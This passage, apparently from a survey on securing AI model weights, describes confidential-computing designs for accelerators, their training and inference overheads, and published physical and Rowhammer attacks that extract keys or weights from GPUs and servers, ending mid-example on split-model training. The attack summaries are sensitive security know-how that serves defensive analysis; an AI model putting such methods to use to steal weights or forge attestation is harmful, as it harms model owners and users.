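Hardware makers have mostly restricted who can reach the weights rather than what a chip can do with them. The accelerator can still run any program, but inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) that the host cannot read. Before sending any weights, their owner uses attestation to check which program will run, because the protection depends on that program not leaking them.

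### One training job from start to finish

Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, describe a complete training job of this kind. Their design, ITX, is an experimental extension of an accelerator from the British company Graphcore. It is meant for jobs involving several parties who don't trust each other, such as when a developer trains a model on two hospitals' records using a cloud company's machine.

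The developer compiles the training program on a computer they trust, then encrypts the program and the starting weights. The compiler also produces a manifest that describes the job, including who will receive the finished model. The hospitals encrypt their records with their own keys. Everyone uploads their files to the cloud company's host, which can store them but not read them.

When the host starts the job, a small security processor next to the accelerator switches the accelerator into a "trusted mode". From then on, the host can't reach the accelerator's memory or change its settings. The security processor erases the memory and signs an attestation report covering the settings, the manifest and a fresh public value for exchanging keys.

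The developer and the hospitals verify the report's signature using the manufacturer's certificates and check that the report describes the job they agreed to. Each then sends its keys to the security processor, encrypted so that only that processor can decrypt them. The developer and the hospitals can then go offline.

In a cloud service, the owner of the weights can leave these checks to a key management service, which holds keys and releases them under fixed rules. In the version that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the protected program creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in its attestation report. The service checks the report, uses that public key to encrypt the key that decrypts the weights, and sends back the result. Anyone who intercepts the reply can't decrypt it, because the matching private key never leaves the protected program.

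The ITX accelerator now loads the program and the data. Encryption circuits on the chip decrypt each block as it arrives and reject any block that the host has altered. Software on the chip also checks each block's number, so the host can't repeat or reorder blocks unnoticed. The forward pass, backward pass and weight update use unencrypted numbers, but only inside the chip.

Checkpoints leave the chip encrypted. The security processor derives the encryption key from random numbers that the developer and the hospitals supplied, and can recompute it later only if all of them agree to resume the job. The attestation report identifies the checkpoint the job is resuming from, so the parties can notice if the host tries to resume from an older one.

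When training ends, the accelerator encrypts the finished weights for the recipients listed in the manifest. If the developer is one of them, it can read the weights. The weights can stay hidden from everyone only if the only recipient is another TEE that runs the finished model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention training inside a TEE as an option for models that need the highest security levels. Their simpler alternative is to train on well-guarded ordinary servers and destroy the unencrypted weights once an encrypted copy exists.

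### Who can still read the weights

Whoever writes the approved program has the most power over the weights. Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the program contains a line that copies weights into a log file, the accelerator will run that line, and the attestation report will correctly confirm that the approved program is running.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that everyone with something to protect be able to read the program's source code. An attacker who controls the computer that compiles the program can still add a leak that doesn't appear in the source. The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file, so each party can compile the program and compare the results. ITX relies on the same check.

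A training program takes more work to review than an inference program, which only runs finished models. An inference program can load many different models and may rarely need to change, while a training program may change several times during a run, as DeepSeek's did. Each new version would need another review, and an insider could exploit a rushed one.

An attacker can run an old version of an approved program with a known flaw, pass attestation, receive the key and then exploit the flaw. The key service must therefore stop accepting a program as soon as its owner retires it. It should also refuse programs running in debug mode, which lets outsiders inspect them.

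Anyone who can edit the key service's rules can get the weights without attacking the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the administrator's account at a cloud company. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, adds themselves to the list of approved users and decrypts the weights.

If the owner runs the key service on their own machine, they don't have to trust the cloud company with it, but they have to build and secure it themselves. The key service can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. It is awkward in practice because some TEEs have no permanent storage and would lose the key when they shut down.

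*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) addresses a threat from administrators that exists even when the hardware works perfectly. Kubernetes, a program that many cloud customers use to manage their software, lets an administrator open a command line inside a protected virtual machine and act as its most privileged user. The ENCLAVEX system releases keys only to the application that needs them, after checking that application separately. It also disables the functions that would let the administrator copy the application's memory.

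### ITX: a fixed program on a single chip

Graphcore's accelerator suits this kind of protection because it keeps its working data in about 900 megabytes of on-chip memory, so there is no attached memory for an attacker to tap. The compiler also sets in advance when every part of the chip computes and exchanges data, so the finished program fixes the entire sequence of operations. A GPU, by contrast, receives instructions from the host throughout the job.

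Vaswani and colleagues point out that shutting out the host also protects the correctness of the result. In GuardNN, a malicious host can issue the wrong instructions, and the user finds out only afterward, if at all. An ITX host can only stop the job or supply bad blocks, which the accelerator rejects.

Dhar and colleagues, who designed a rival system, object that ITX's fixed sequence rules out interactive software, in which a researcher issues one operation at a time. This may not matter much for large training runs, since the SL5 draft would ban interactive work near the weights anyway.

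TSMC manufactured the chip with a 7-nanometer process, and the security circuits took up less than 1% of its area. The prototype did not encrypt the links between accelerators or the link to the security processor, so someone with physical access could tap them. Vaswani and colleagues expected later chips to fix both problems. Their software supported only one accelerator and could not yet resume from an encrypted checkpoint.

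ITX was tested by training three small image-recognition networks. The largest, ResNet-110, took 1,123 seconds with protection and 1,089 without, an increase of 3%. The smallest took 58% longer with protection. Almost all of the extra time went into starting and ending the protected session, which would hardly matter in a run of several weeks. Encryption during training accounted for only 4% of the extra time.

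These measurements come from training on a real chip, and GuardNN has no such measurements. But the chip ran at reduced speed, and the networks were tiny by current standards. At 16 bytes per parameter, 900 megabytes can hold the training state of about 56 million parameters. A trillion-parameter model would need nearly 18,000 such chips, all exchanging data over links that the prototype left unencrypted.

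### Ascend-CC: locking the host out of attached memory

Ascend-CC, which Dhar and colleagues built for Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator, also leaves the host processor out of the trusted area. It works through changes to the accelerator's firmware and the software that controls it, and needs no new circuits.

The host first copies the encrypted model and the user's encrypted data into the accelerator's attached memory. When the host commands the accelerator to run the model, the firmware removes the host's access to that memory. The accelerator decrypts the weights in place only after the host has lost access, and they stay unencrypted in attached memory for the rest of the session. The accelerator encrypts each result before it lets the host collect it.

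The host still writes the list of operations, so it could add one that copies weights into the results. To prevent this, the model's owner calculates an authentication code for the correct sequence of programs. The accelerator decrypts the programs, checks their sequence against that code, and decrypts the weights only if the two match. The SL5 draft proposes a similar sequence check.

Dhar and colleagues measured inference only. For Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the overhead was generally below 0.1%. For a model with 125 million parameters, it was 16% with an input of 50 tokens and 0.9% with 2,000. The overhead is so low because the accelerator only has to encrypt short inputs and outputs once the weights are in place. GuardNN, by contrast, has to encrypt everything it writes to attached memory.

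Ascend-CC's designers expect that developers can train models on it without changing their usual software. However, it encrypts all results with the data supplier's key, so if a training job output its weights, the data supplier could read them. A version that kept the weights secret from the data supplier would need a separate key for checkpoints, as ITX has.

### NVIDIA: protection that starts in the host's processor

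NVIDIA's confidential computing is a commercial product that works with ordinary GPU programs. NVIDIA introduced it with its Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, and continued it with Blackwell chips, including the B200. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists the newer Vera Rubin platform.

The user doesn't trust the owner of the host machine but must still trust part of the machine's processor. The user's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that contains a whole operating system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) confirms that the GPU's protection can't work without such a virtual machine. The processor must have its own suitable TEE, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV.

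According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU's control software runs inside this virtual machine and sets up a shared encryption key with the GPU. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's memory directly, so the two exchange encrypted data through a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that the rest of the host can read but not decrypt. The GPU also turns off its test port and the performance counters that might reveal what it is computing.

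Hopper leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts these links, which NVIDIA calls NVLink, for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine.

Accounts differ on whether weights are encrypted in the memory attached to each GPU. Vaswani and colleagues report that this memory is trusted in Hopper's design because it sits inside the GPU's package. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the GPU decrypts data as it moves into a protected region. But Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe weights in GPU memory as encrypted. The first two accounts are consistent with each other and come from chip designers, so the weights are probably unencrypted in this memory and protected by access controls and packaging.

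In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues criticize Blackwell because its isolation depends on the host processor's TEE. An attacker who breaks that TEE can take the keys it shares with the GPU and issue commands as the user. Dhar and colleagues designed Ascend-CC not to rely on a processor TEE, partly because researchers had already broken several.

| | ITX | Ascend-CC | NVIDIA Hopper | NVIDIA Blackwell |
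|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the host | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Attached memory | None in use | In the clear, host locked out | Probably in the clear, host locked out | Probably in the clear, host locked out |
| Links between accelerators | Unencrypted in the prototype | Not part of the design | Unencrypted | Encrypted, up to eight GPUs |
| Hardware the user must trust | Accelerator, security processor, their connections | Accelerator | GPU and host processor | GPU and host processor |
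| Attacks left out | Power analysis, probing the chip, most timing attacks | Side channels, denial of service | Sophisticated physical attacks, denial of service | Sophisticated physical attacks, denial of service |

In every column, the user must also trust the manufacturer and the approved program. The trusted software in NVIDIA's design includes the virtual machine's operating system and the GPU's control software, which gives an attacker many more places to look for bugs.

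The host can partly protect an accelerator that has no protection of its own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe machines in which only the processor's TEE can access the accelerator. They warn that this is "not airtight", because data travels unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator.

### What protection costs in inference

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without protection on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. Protected inference was about 1 to 3% slower when they configured the software well, and often 30 to 40% slower with standard software.

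| GPUs | Model and software | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 | 8 billion parameters, standard software | 34–39% |
| One B200 | 72 billion parameters, modified software | Usually under 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Four B200s | 229 billion parameters, modified software | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | The same model and software | About 3% |

The difference comes mainly from how often the GPU communicates with the host. Starting a kernel took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because the command travels through an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with about 181 kernels per token, protection raised the time per token from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software recorded all the kernels and started them with one command, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. Pour Demain's audit of a model on H200 GPUs had the same launch delays when its inspection tool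 could not use recordings.

Standard software also copies each new token back to the host while the GPU works on the next one, but with protection on, the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which removed nearly all the delay on a single GPU. NVIDIA likewise says that the overhead of submitting work is often the larger source of delay in protected inference.

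Even well-configured software is slower on some tasks. With inputs of 1,024 tokens, the eight-GPU system lost 14% of its throughput with 256-token answers but only about 1% with 2,048-token answers. Reading the prompt makes the GPUs exchange a lot of data at once, and a long answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens.

Schambach and colleagues found larger losses on an H200 running a model of 8 billion parameters with NVIDIA's own server software. Throughput fell by 63% when the GPU handled one request at a time and by 35% when it handled 64. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell confidential computing or cloud services, so this test isn't fully independent either. But reporting large losses doesn't help to sell those products, and the results agree with Asad and Grunseid's measurements on standard software. Customers who turn protection on without changing anything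 else should therefore expect to lose a third or more of their throughput on small models.

### Why training costs more

Asad and Grunseid also trained two models on all eight B200s:

| Model | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| 43 billion parameters, mixture-of-experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

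They summarize the cost of protected training as 10 to 13%, which leaves out the 8-bit run.

The matrix multiplications were no slower. The extra time came from traffic between the GPUs, all of which Blackwell encrypts. In the 41-billion-parameter model, each GPU holds a slice of every large weight matrix, so it can compute only part of a layer's result, and the GPUs have to add their parts together before the next layer can start. In the mixture-of-experts model, they instead send tokens to whichever GPU holds the right component network.

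When a model generates text, its GPUs exchange data for only one new token per request at a time. In training, the GPUs process whole texts at once and also exchange data in the backward pass, so moving data takes up much more of each step.

Encryption slowed direct transfers over the links by 11 to 18%. In the operation that adds up partial results, speed fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a drop of 16%, though the paper gives it as 10%. Very small transfers took about four times as long.

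The lower link speed can't explain the whole 24% increase in the 8-bit run. A link that is 18% slower takes 22% longer to send the same data, so even a training step that consisted entirely of transfers would take only 22% longer. Delays on small transfers or in starting kernels must account for some of the rest. Even without protection, the 8-bit run was slower than the 16-bit run, which suggests that its software was poorly tuned. Better software might reduce the 24%, but it can't remove the overhead of encrypting the links.

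Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured far larger slowdowns in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. They trained six models on up to eight GPUs. Each GPU had a complete copy of the model and trained on different examples, so the GPUs had to combine their gradients at every step. With four GPUs, protected steps took an average of 8.7 times as long as unprotected ones, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

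The GPUs pass gradients around a ring. With `n` GPUs, each one sends and receives `2(n − 1)` times to combine one batch of gradients. It has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives, which makes

`4(n − 1)` operations per batch.

With four GPUs, each GPU performs 12 of these operations per batch. The software divided GPT-2 XL's gradients into 142 batches per step, so each GPU performed 12 × 142 = 1,704 operations per step. Small batches ordinarily save time because the GPUs can send one while they compute the next. With encryption, the fixed overhead of each batch outweighed that benefit. Lee and colleagues used larger batches and reduced the slowdown to about threefold.

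These figures don't apply to Blackwell. NVIDIA had not released the software for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption kernels, which ran on the GPUs' general-purpose circuits. On a single H100, their kernels and NVIDIA's protection had similar running times, but this comparison didn't test the links between GPUs. GPT-2 XL also processed only one text per GPU at a time, so there was little computation relative to the encryption overhead.

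The two sets of tests together suggest that protected training is practical only if the chips have dedicated circuits for encrypting their links. The better estimate of the overhead on Blackwell is 11 to 24%, although it comes from a vendor and a single machine.

### From eight GPUs to a frontier cluster

Links between machines are a harder problem. Normally a GPU can send data straight to the network card, but Asad and Grunseid report that Blackwell blocks this when protection is on. The data must instead pass through the processor's TEE on both machines, and each GPU's encrypted connection to its processor carries only about 10 gigabytes per second.

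They did not measure training across machines, but a rough calculation shows the problem. Suppose two machines each train a copy of the 43-billion-parameter model and combine their gradients at every step. At 16 bits per value, the gradients take up 86 gigabytes, or about 11 gigabytes per GPU if split evenly. Each GPU would need at least 1.1 seconds to send its share, nearly half of the 2.4 seconds that a protected step takes on one machine. Software could hide some of this delay by sending gradients while the backward pass is running.

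A newer standard, TDISP, would let the GPU and the network card join the virtual machine's trusted area and exchange data directly. Both devices and the processor must support it, and the system Asad and Grunseid tested did not.

NVIDIA's newest generation protects a larger group of chips together. VentureBeat reports that a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. That is nine times as many GPUs as Blackwell protects together. But a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, the number Meta used for Llama 3, would fill 228 of these racks, which would still have to exchange gradients with one another.

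No frontier developer appears to have announced that it trains its largest models this way. The available hardware suits smaller jobs much better. A developer could fine-tune a model that fits on eight Blackwell GPUs without letting the cloud company read the weights, though training steps would take perhaps 10% to 25% longer.

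## Physical attacks on the chip and protection against tampering

A cloud company that can't read the weights through software could still open the machine. NVIDIA's protection doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, and neither do the Intel and AMD processor TEEs it depends on. This exclusion seemed less serious when such attacks were thought to be expensive. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that tapping a server's memory takes about $170,000 of equipment, but they did it for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. RAND assumes that even SL1 attackers, the weakest on its scale, have that much money, though few amateurs would have the skill.

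### Memory and its wiring

A server's processor keeps most of its data in memory modules that plug into the motherboard. A TEE encrypts this data, so the wires to the modules carry only ciphertext. In 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only records what passes along the wires. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts its cost below $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that it extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes. Battering RAM alters the signals instead, which lets an attacker reach protected memory through a different address. Researchers at KU Leuven built it with colleagues in Birmingham, and KU Leuven says the board cost less than 50 euros, worked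 on Intel and AMD servers, and left no trace. Both attacks were on DDR4, an older type of memory, but TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, which current servers use.

Recording ciphertext is useful because these processors, unlike GuardNN, always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Suppose a program repeatedly uses two secret bits to choose one of four values, then copies that value to the same memory address. An observer has learned that the four values appear there as A7, 3C, 90 and 5E. If 3C appears, the program chose the second value, so the secret bits are 01. Signing a message involves many such choices, and Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key by observing a single signing operation.

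A stolen attestation key does more damage than a leak from one machine, because its holder can sign false statements about other machines. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail attack took about 15 minutes, and a forged report with nonsensical contents passed at Intel's highest trust level. Chuang and colleagues also presented another computer's GPU attestation as their own, then ran GPU software without protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. A dishonest cloud operator could use the same method to make a key service send the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine.

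Intel and AMD do not plan to fix this. Intel (2025) considers such attacks outside what its memory encryption covers, and declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. It recommends an integrity feature on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that NVIDIA acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement. Software can't repair the encryption circuits, but the owner of the weights can release keys only to specific processors they know are in a guarded building.

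The GPU's own memory has no socket for an interposer. *CloakLM* (2026) confirms that the weights there are unencrypted in NVIDIA's protected mode, and calls the overhead of encrypting that memory prohibitive. But Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and its memory would take about 11% of the chip's computing power, and suggest that dedicated circuits might reduce that share.

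### Power use and electromagnetic emission

When a number in a register changes, some of its bits flip, and each flip uses a little power and emits a faint signal. An attacker who knows the input to a multiplication can guess the weight, predict how many bits would flip, and compare the prediction with measurements. Suppose the register starts at zero and the weight is either 3 or 5:

| Known input | Product and bits flipped if the weight is 3 | Product and bits flipped if the weight is 5 |
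|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 = 00011, 2 bits | 5 = 00101, 2 bits |
| 3 | 9 = 01001, 2 bits | 15 = 01111, 4 bits |
| 5 | 15 = 01111, 4 bits | 25 = 11001, 3 bits |

If the signal is weak for the first two inputs and strong for the third, the weight is 3. A real GPU does many calculations at once, so the attacker needs a huge number of recordings to average out the noise.

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to recover weights from a GPU in this way. They attacked the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small NVIDIA computers for products such as cameras and drones. They removed the heatsink and held a probe near the chip while it ran an image-recognition network. On the Jetson Nano they recovered 9,564 parameters from two layers. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports that the attack took about 15 million recordings over 10 days. Each 16-bit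 weight then took six minutes of computation. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

At six minutes per weight, recovering a trillion weights would take 11 million years of computing. The work divides easily among machines, but stealing a frontier model would still be impractical. A LoRA add-on is a more realistic target if the base model is public. At the same rate, 100 machines could recover an add-on of 640,000 weights in less than a month.

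In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) improved the attack and extended it to Tensor Cores, the matrix-multiplication circuits that large models depend on. By modeling a whole group of parallel calculations instead of one, they extracted all 288 weights of a small layer on a Jetson Orin Nano. They typically needed 100,000 to 300,000 recordings per weight, compared with millions in some earlier attacks.

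Horvath and colleagues also tested an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, while it ran a language model with a billion parameters. An antenna one meter away, behind glass, picked up signals that depended on the weights. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights in a group and wanted the eighth, which left 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. They say this long-range attack is not yet practical.

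Neither team tested a data-center GPU. The Jetson Nano has one of the processing units that *BarraCUDA* targets and the Orin Nano has eight, while NVIDIA's Blackwell chip has 192. An attacker might need a probe for each unit in use, and a cooling system would be in the way.

Training should also be harder to attack than inference, because every weight changes after each step, so the attacker can't keep recording the same value for days. But a single step uses each weight on thousands of tokens, and the *Kraken* method can combine several uses from one recording. The attacker must also know the inputs, and someone who supplies the training data can easily know them, at least in the first layer.

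Emissions can reveal data as well as weights. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes recovering a model's output and its users' prompts from signals that small devices emit.

### Deliberate faults

An attacker can also cause hardware errors that help the attack. Rowhammer does this using only software running on the machine. The program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that electric charge leaks from a neighboring row and a bit flips.

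In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to take over an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a GPU found in workstations and some cloud servers. The GPU's page tables determine which parts of memory each program may use. The attack flips a bit in an entry of the attacker's own page table so that the entry points to another page table. The attacker can then edit that table to gain access to all of the GPU's memory. Lin and colleagues read another program's language model weights and cryptographic keys, then took control of the host computer.

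The attack assumed that the GPU's error correction was off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that leave it off by default on such GPUs, since it can slow them by up to 10% and takes 6% of their memory. When they published in May 2026, nobody had shown a Rowhammer attack on the high-bandwidth memory of data-center accelerators. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice, which suggests that several generations may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell. An accelerator that runs only approved kernels would be much safer, because the attacker could not run the program that causes the bit flips.

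Other faults require access to the power supply. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching, in which a brief disturbance makes a chip accept firmware that should have failed its signature check. This attack would be serious for a design such as Ascend-CC, where firmware locks out the host. The usual defense is to repeat each important check, so that a single glitch isn't enough.

### Opening the chip

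An attacker with laboratory equipment can go inside the package. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so the *Kraken* team could photograph the Orin Nano's circuits and find the best places for their probe. Petrie and Aarne list needles that touch individual wires and lasers that sense the voltage in a register. Altering the circuits would probably take a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale.

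An attacker with such tools would probably target the encryption key rather than the weights. A key may be only 32 bytes long and could unlock a complete checkpoint. The weights are spread over many accelerators and pass through the registers in small pieces, unless they are part of the chip's wiring.

### Random shares and keys from manufacturing variation

A chip can defend against power measurements by splitting each secret bit into random shares that XOR to the original. For example, it could store a 0 as 1, 0 and 1, since 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0, or as 0, 1 and 1. The chip works on the shares separately, so no single operation handles the real bit, and the power used by any one operation looks random.

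MIT News' *This tiny chip can safeguard user data while enabling efficient computing* describes a 2024 chip that protects neural networks from physical attacks. The chip is a digital in-memory accelerator, which saves energy by calculating inside the memory that holds the data. It performs millions of operations at once, so generating fresh random bits to protect them all would have been impractical. The designers rearranged the calculations so that those bits weren't needed. The chip also encrypts the part of the model stored in memory outside the chip.

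The designers attacked their own chip. They extracted the secrets of an unprotected version after about 5,000 measurements, but recovered nothing from the protected one after millions of attempts. The protection made the chip larger and less energy-efficient but didn't affect its accuracy. The chip is for phones and similar devices, and the tests did not involve training. A simple design with three shares would need at least three times as many circuits or steps for each multiplication, which a frontier developer would be unlikely to accept for a large run. For GPUs, Horvath and colleagues mention shuffling the order of the multiplications, which adds less overhead and keeps the attacker from knowing which weight produced which signal.

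The MIT chip makes its own encryption key with a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing variations. For instance, one wire may be slightly thicker than another, so a memory cell tends to settle at 1 instead of 0. Reading many cells gives a different key for each chip. The key doesn't have to be stored, so an attacker who scans the chip with the power off won't find it.

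The key is in the chip's wires and registers while the chip uses it, so a probe could still read it there. A PUF key is also unique to one chip, so it can't replace the shared key that a training cluster needs for its checkpoints. Each chip could use its PUF key to protect its own copy of the shared key, but that gives an attacker many places to look for it.

### A sealed enclosure for AI accelerators

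Makers of hardware security modules have long sealed them in cases that erase the keys if someone breaks in. FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic devices, sets tests for such cases. According to Petrie and Aarne, only four devices on sale in April 2025 had the standard's highest rating. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older device from IBM, one of their makers.

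Petrie and Aarne propose a similar enclosure for AI accelerators as part of flexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantees"), a design intended mainly to let developers prove that they follow agreed rules. The secure enclosure would also hold a small processor that monitors the accelerator's use. In one version, all data entering or leaving passes through the interlock, this processor's part of the hardware, which encrypts whatever leaves. Encrypting the links between GPUs would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting the connection to the host about 0.5%.

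A thin conductor winds back and forth through the enclosure's walls, and a circuit constantly measures its electrical properties. Drilling through a wall changes the measurement. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden changes in temperature. A battery keeps them running when someone unplugs the machine.

An enclosure that protects weights must erase the keys and data before an intruder reaches them. For some other purposes it only has to show afterward that someone opened it, but a thief needs to copy the weights only once. Erasing a key is fast, but the weights in a GPU's memory are unencrypted, so the enclosure must erase them too. An H100 transfers about 3 terabytes per second to and from its memory, so overwriting 80 gigabytes would take at least 27 milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some attacks call for a response within milliseconds, so encrypting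 the memory, which would leave only the key to erase, would make the enclosure much more effective.

They also consider using a PUF to derive the key from the electrical properties of the wall's conductor. Cutting the conductor would then destroy the key, and no battery would be needed. But reading such a key may take seconds, so the fast sensors would still be necessary.

Cooling is the most awkward part of the design. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and a sealed enclosure would trap the heat. If the enclosure wall runs between the chip and its cooling plate, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure surrounds both, air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, with radio sensors that detect changes in the foam's shape. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside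 the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

How much to put in each box depends partly on repairs. A box around a whole rack is easier to design than one around each chip, because it doesn't have to fit a particular accelerator. But staff should ideally never open it, and at Meta's estimated failure rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would have a failure about every 17 days. Many failures need only a restart. For the rest, the builder could include spare accelerators, as makers of solid-state drives include spare memory. This is easier in NVIDIA's racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grids of TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts its neighbors. A larger box also exposes more accelerators if an attacker gets in.

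Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2%, rising to 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with strong support from senior leaders. They estimate that accelerators with the new hardware built in would take about 4 to 8 years to replace existing ones at the frontier. Adding an enclosure to finished accelerators would be faster, but nobody has yet built one for them.

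### Guarded sites and states that hold the hardware

The building can provide some protection. Metal shielding would stop the long-range attack in *Kraken*, though not a probe held against the chip. Locked cages and cameras make it harder to install an interposer. These measures work when the owner of the weights controls the site or trusts the company that does. Researchers at KU Leuven warn that maintenance staff or a government could get the brief access needed for an attack.

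Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers a site owned by a state that wants to cheat. The state can study the machines for as long as it likes and may have influence over the companies that make them. She describes tapping the memory wires as "relatively low-hanging fruit" for such a state. She thinks TEEs are worth developing for AI agreements, but doesn't think today's hardware is good enough.

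Petrie and Aarne largely agree about current products, and they think states can probably break even the best existing enclosures. They have more hope for layered defenses, such as a chip-level barrier inside a sealed rack, with cameras outside and visits from inspectors. An attacker would have to defeat each layer without setting off the others. This could well be enough for checking compliance with a treaty, because a cheat would have to tamper with a large share of a data center's accelerators, and some attempts would probably fail visibly.

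Secret weights don't have that advantage, because one undetected attack may be enough to expose them. A compromised accelerator also receives more than its own share of the model, since the chips constantly send each other pieces of the weights. In flexHEG's proposed network, each accelerator encrypts what it sends with one key that all its recipients share, so an attacker who breaks into one recipient can read every message sent under that key. Layers of protection can still make theft slow and expensive at a site that the owner guards. If a hostile state holds the machines, it is safer to share Gloria Z's caution.

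### The chip's designer and factory

All of these defenses rely on the chip's manufacturer. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD issue the certificates used in their chips' attestation. Gloria Z points out that anyone who obtains a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can produce valid attestation reports without having the chip. A PUF would reduce this risk because the chip would make its own secret and the factory would not need a copy, but someone would still have to confirm which public keys belong to genuine chips.

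A hidden flaw in the circuits is harder to rule out. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish security chip designs for anyone to examine, and some commercial products, including Chromebooks, contain open designs of this kind. But a buyer can't easily tell whether the factory followed the published design. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the design. FPGAs are another option, because their regular structure makes added circuits easier to spot and the manufacturer can't know in advance which circuit will go where.

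They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's answer. This protects the correctness of a decision, such as whether to allow a program to run, but not a secret that all three processors can read, because any one of them could leak it.

Nobody is likely to publish the complete design of a leading accelerator, but the interlock could reduce how much of that design the owner has to trust. If a small, open circuit encrypts all data leaving the accelerator, a hidden flaw elsewhere in the chip can't simply send the weights out over the network. An accelerator designed to leak the weights could still signal them to someone nearby by varying its power use, so the owner would also need to shield the machine and smooth its power supply.

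## Training with weights that are split or encrypted throughout

Every accelerator described so far works on unencrypted weights somewhere inside the chip, so the model's owner has to trust the chip's maker. Other methods avoid this by never letting one machine hold the whole model in usable form. Developers can split a model by layers, split every number among several servers, or calculate on numbers that stay encrypted.

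### Splitting a model among strangers

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2025) describes a way to split a model by layers. The paper comes from Pluralis Research, a company that wants many participants to pool their machines over the internet, train a large model together and share the income from it. The plan fails if any participant can copy the whole model, so each holds only one "stage", a group of consecutive layers, and passes activations to whoever holds the next one. The code and the training data can be public.

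Splitting the model is not enough, because a participant could keep leaving and rejoining under new names until they had copied every stage. Long and colleagues prevent this by repeatedly changing the stages in a way that leaves the whole model's behavior intact. Suppose two neighboring stages each consist of one matrix. For any invertible matrix `T`,

`W₂W₁ = (W₂T⁻¹)(TW₁)`

because `T⁻¹` and `T` cancel. The holder of `W₁` picks a random `T`, replaces `W₁` with `TW₁` and sends `T` to the neighbor, who replaces `W₂` with `W₂T⁻¹`. Both then delete `T`. For example:

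```
W1 = | 1  2 |    W2 = | 2  1 |    W2 W1 = | 2  5 |
     | 0  1 |         | 1  1 |            | 1  3 |

T  = | 0 -1 |    T W1 = | 0 -1 |    W2 T^-1 = | -1  2 |
     | 1  0 |           | 1  2 |              | -1  1 |

new parts together:      (W2 T^-1)(T W1) = | 2  5 |

| 1  3 |

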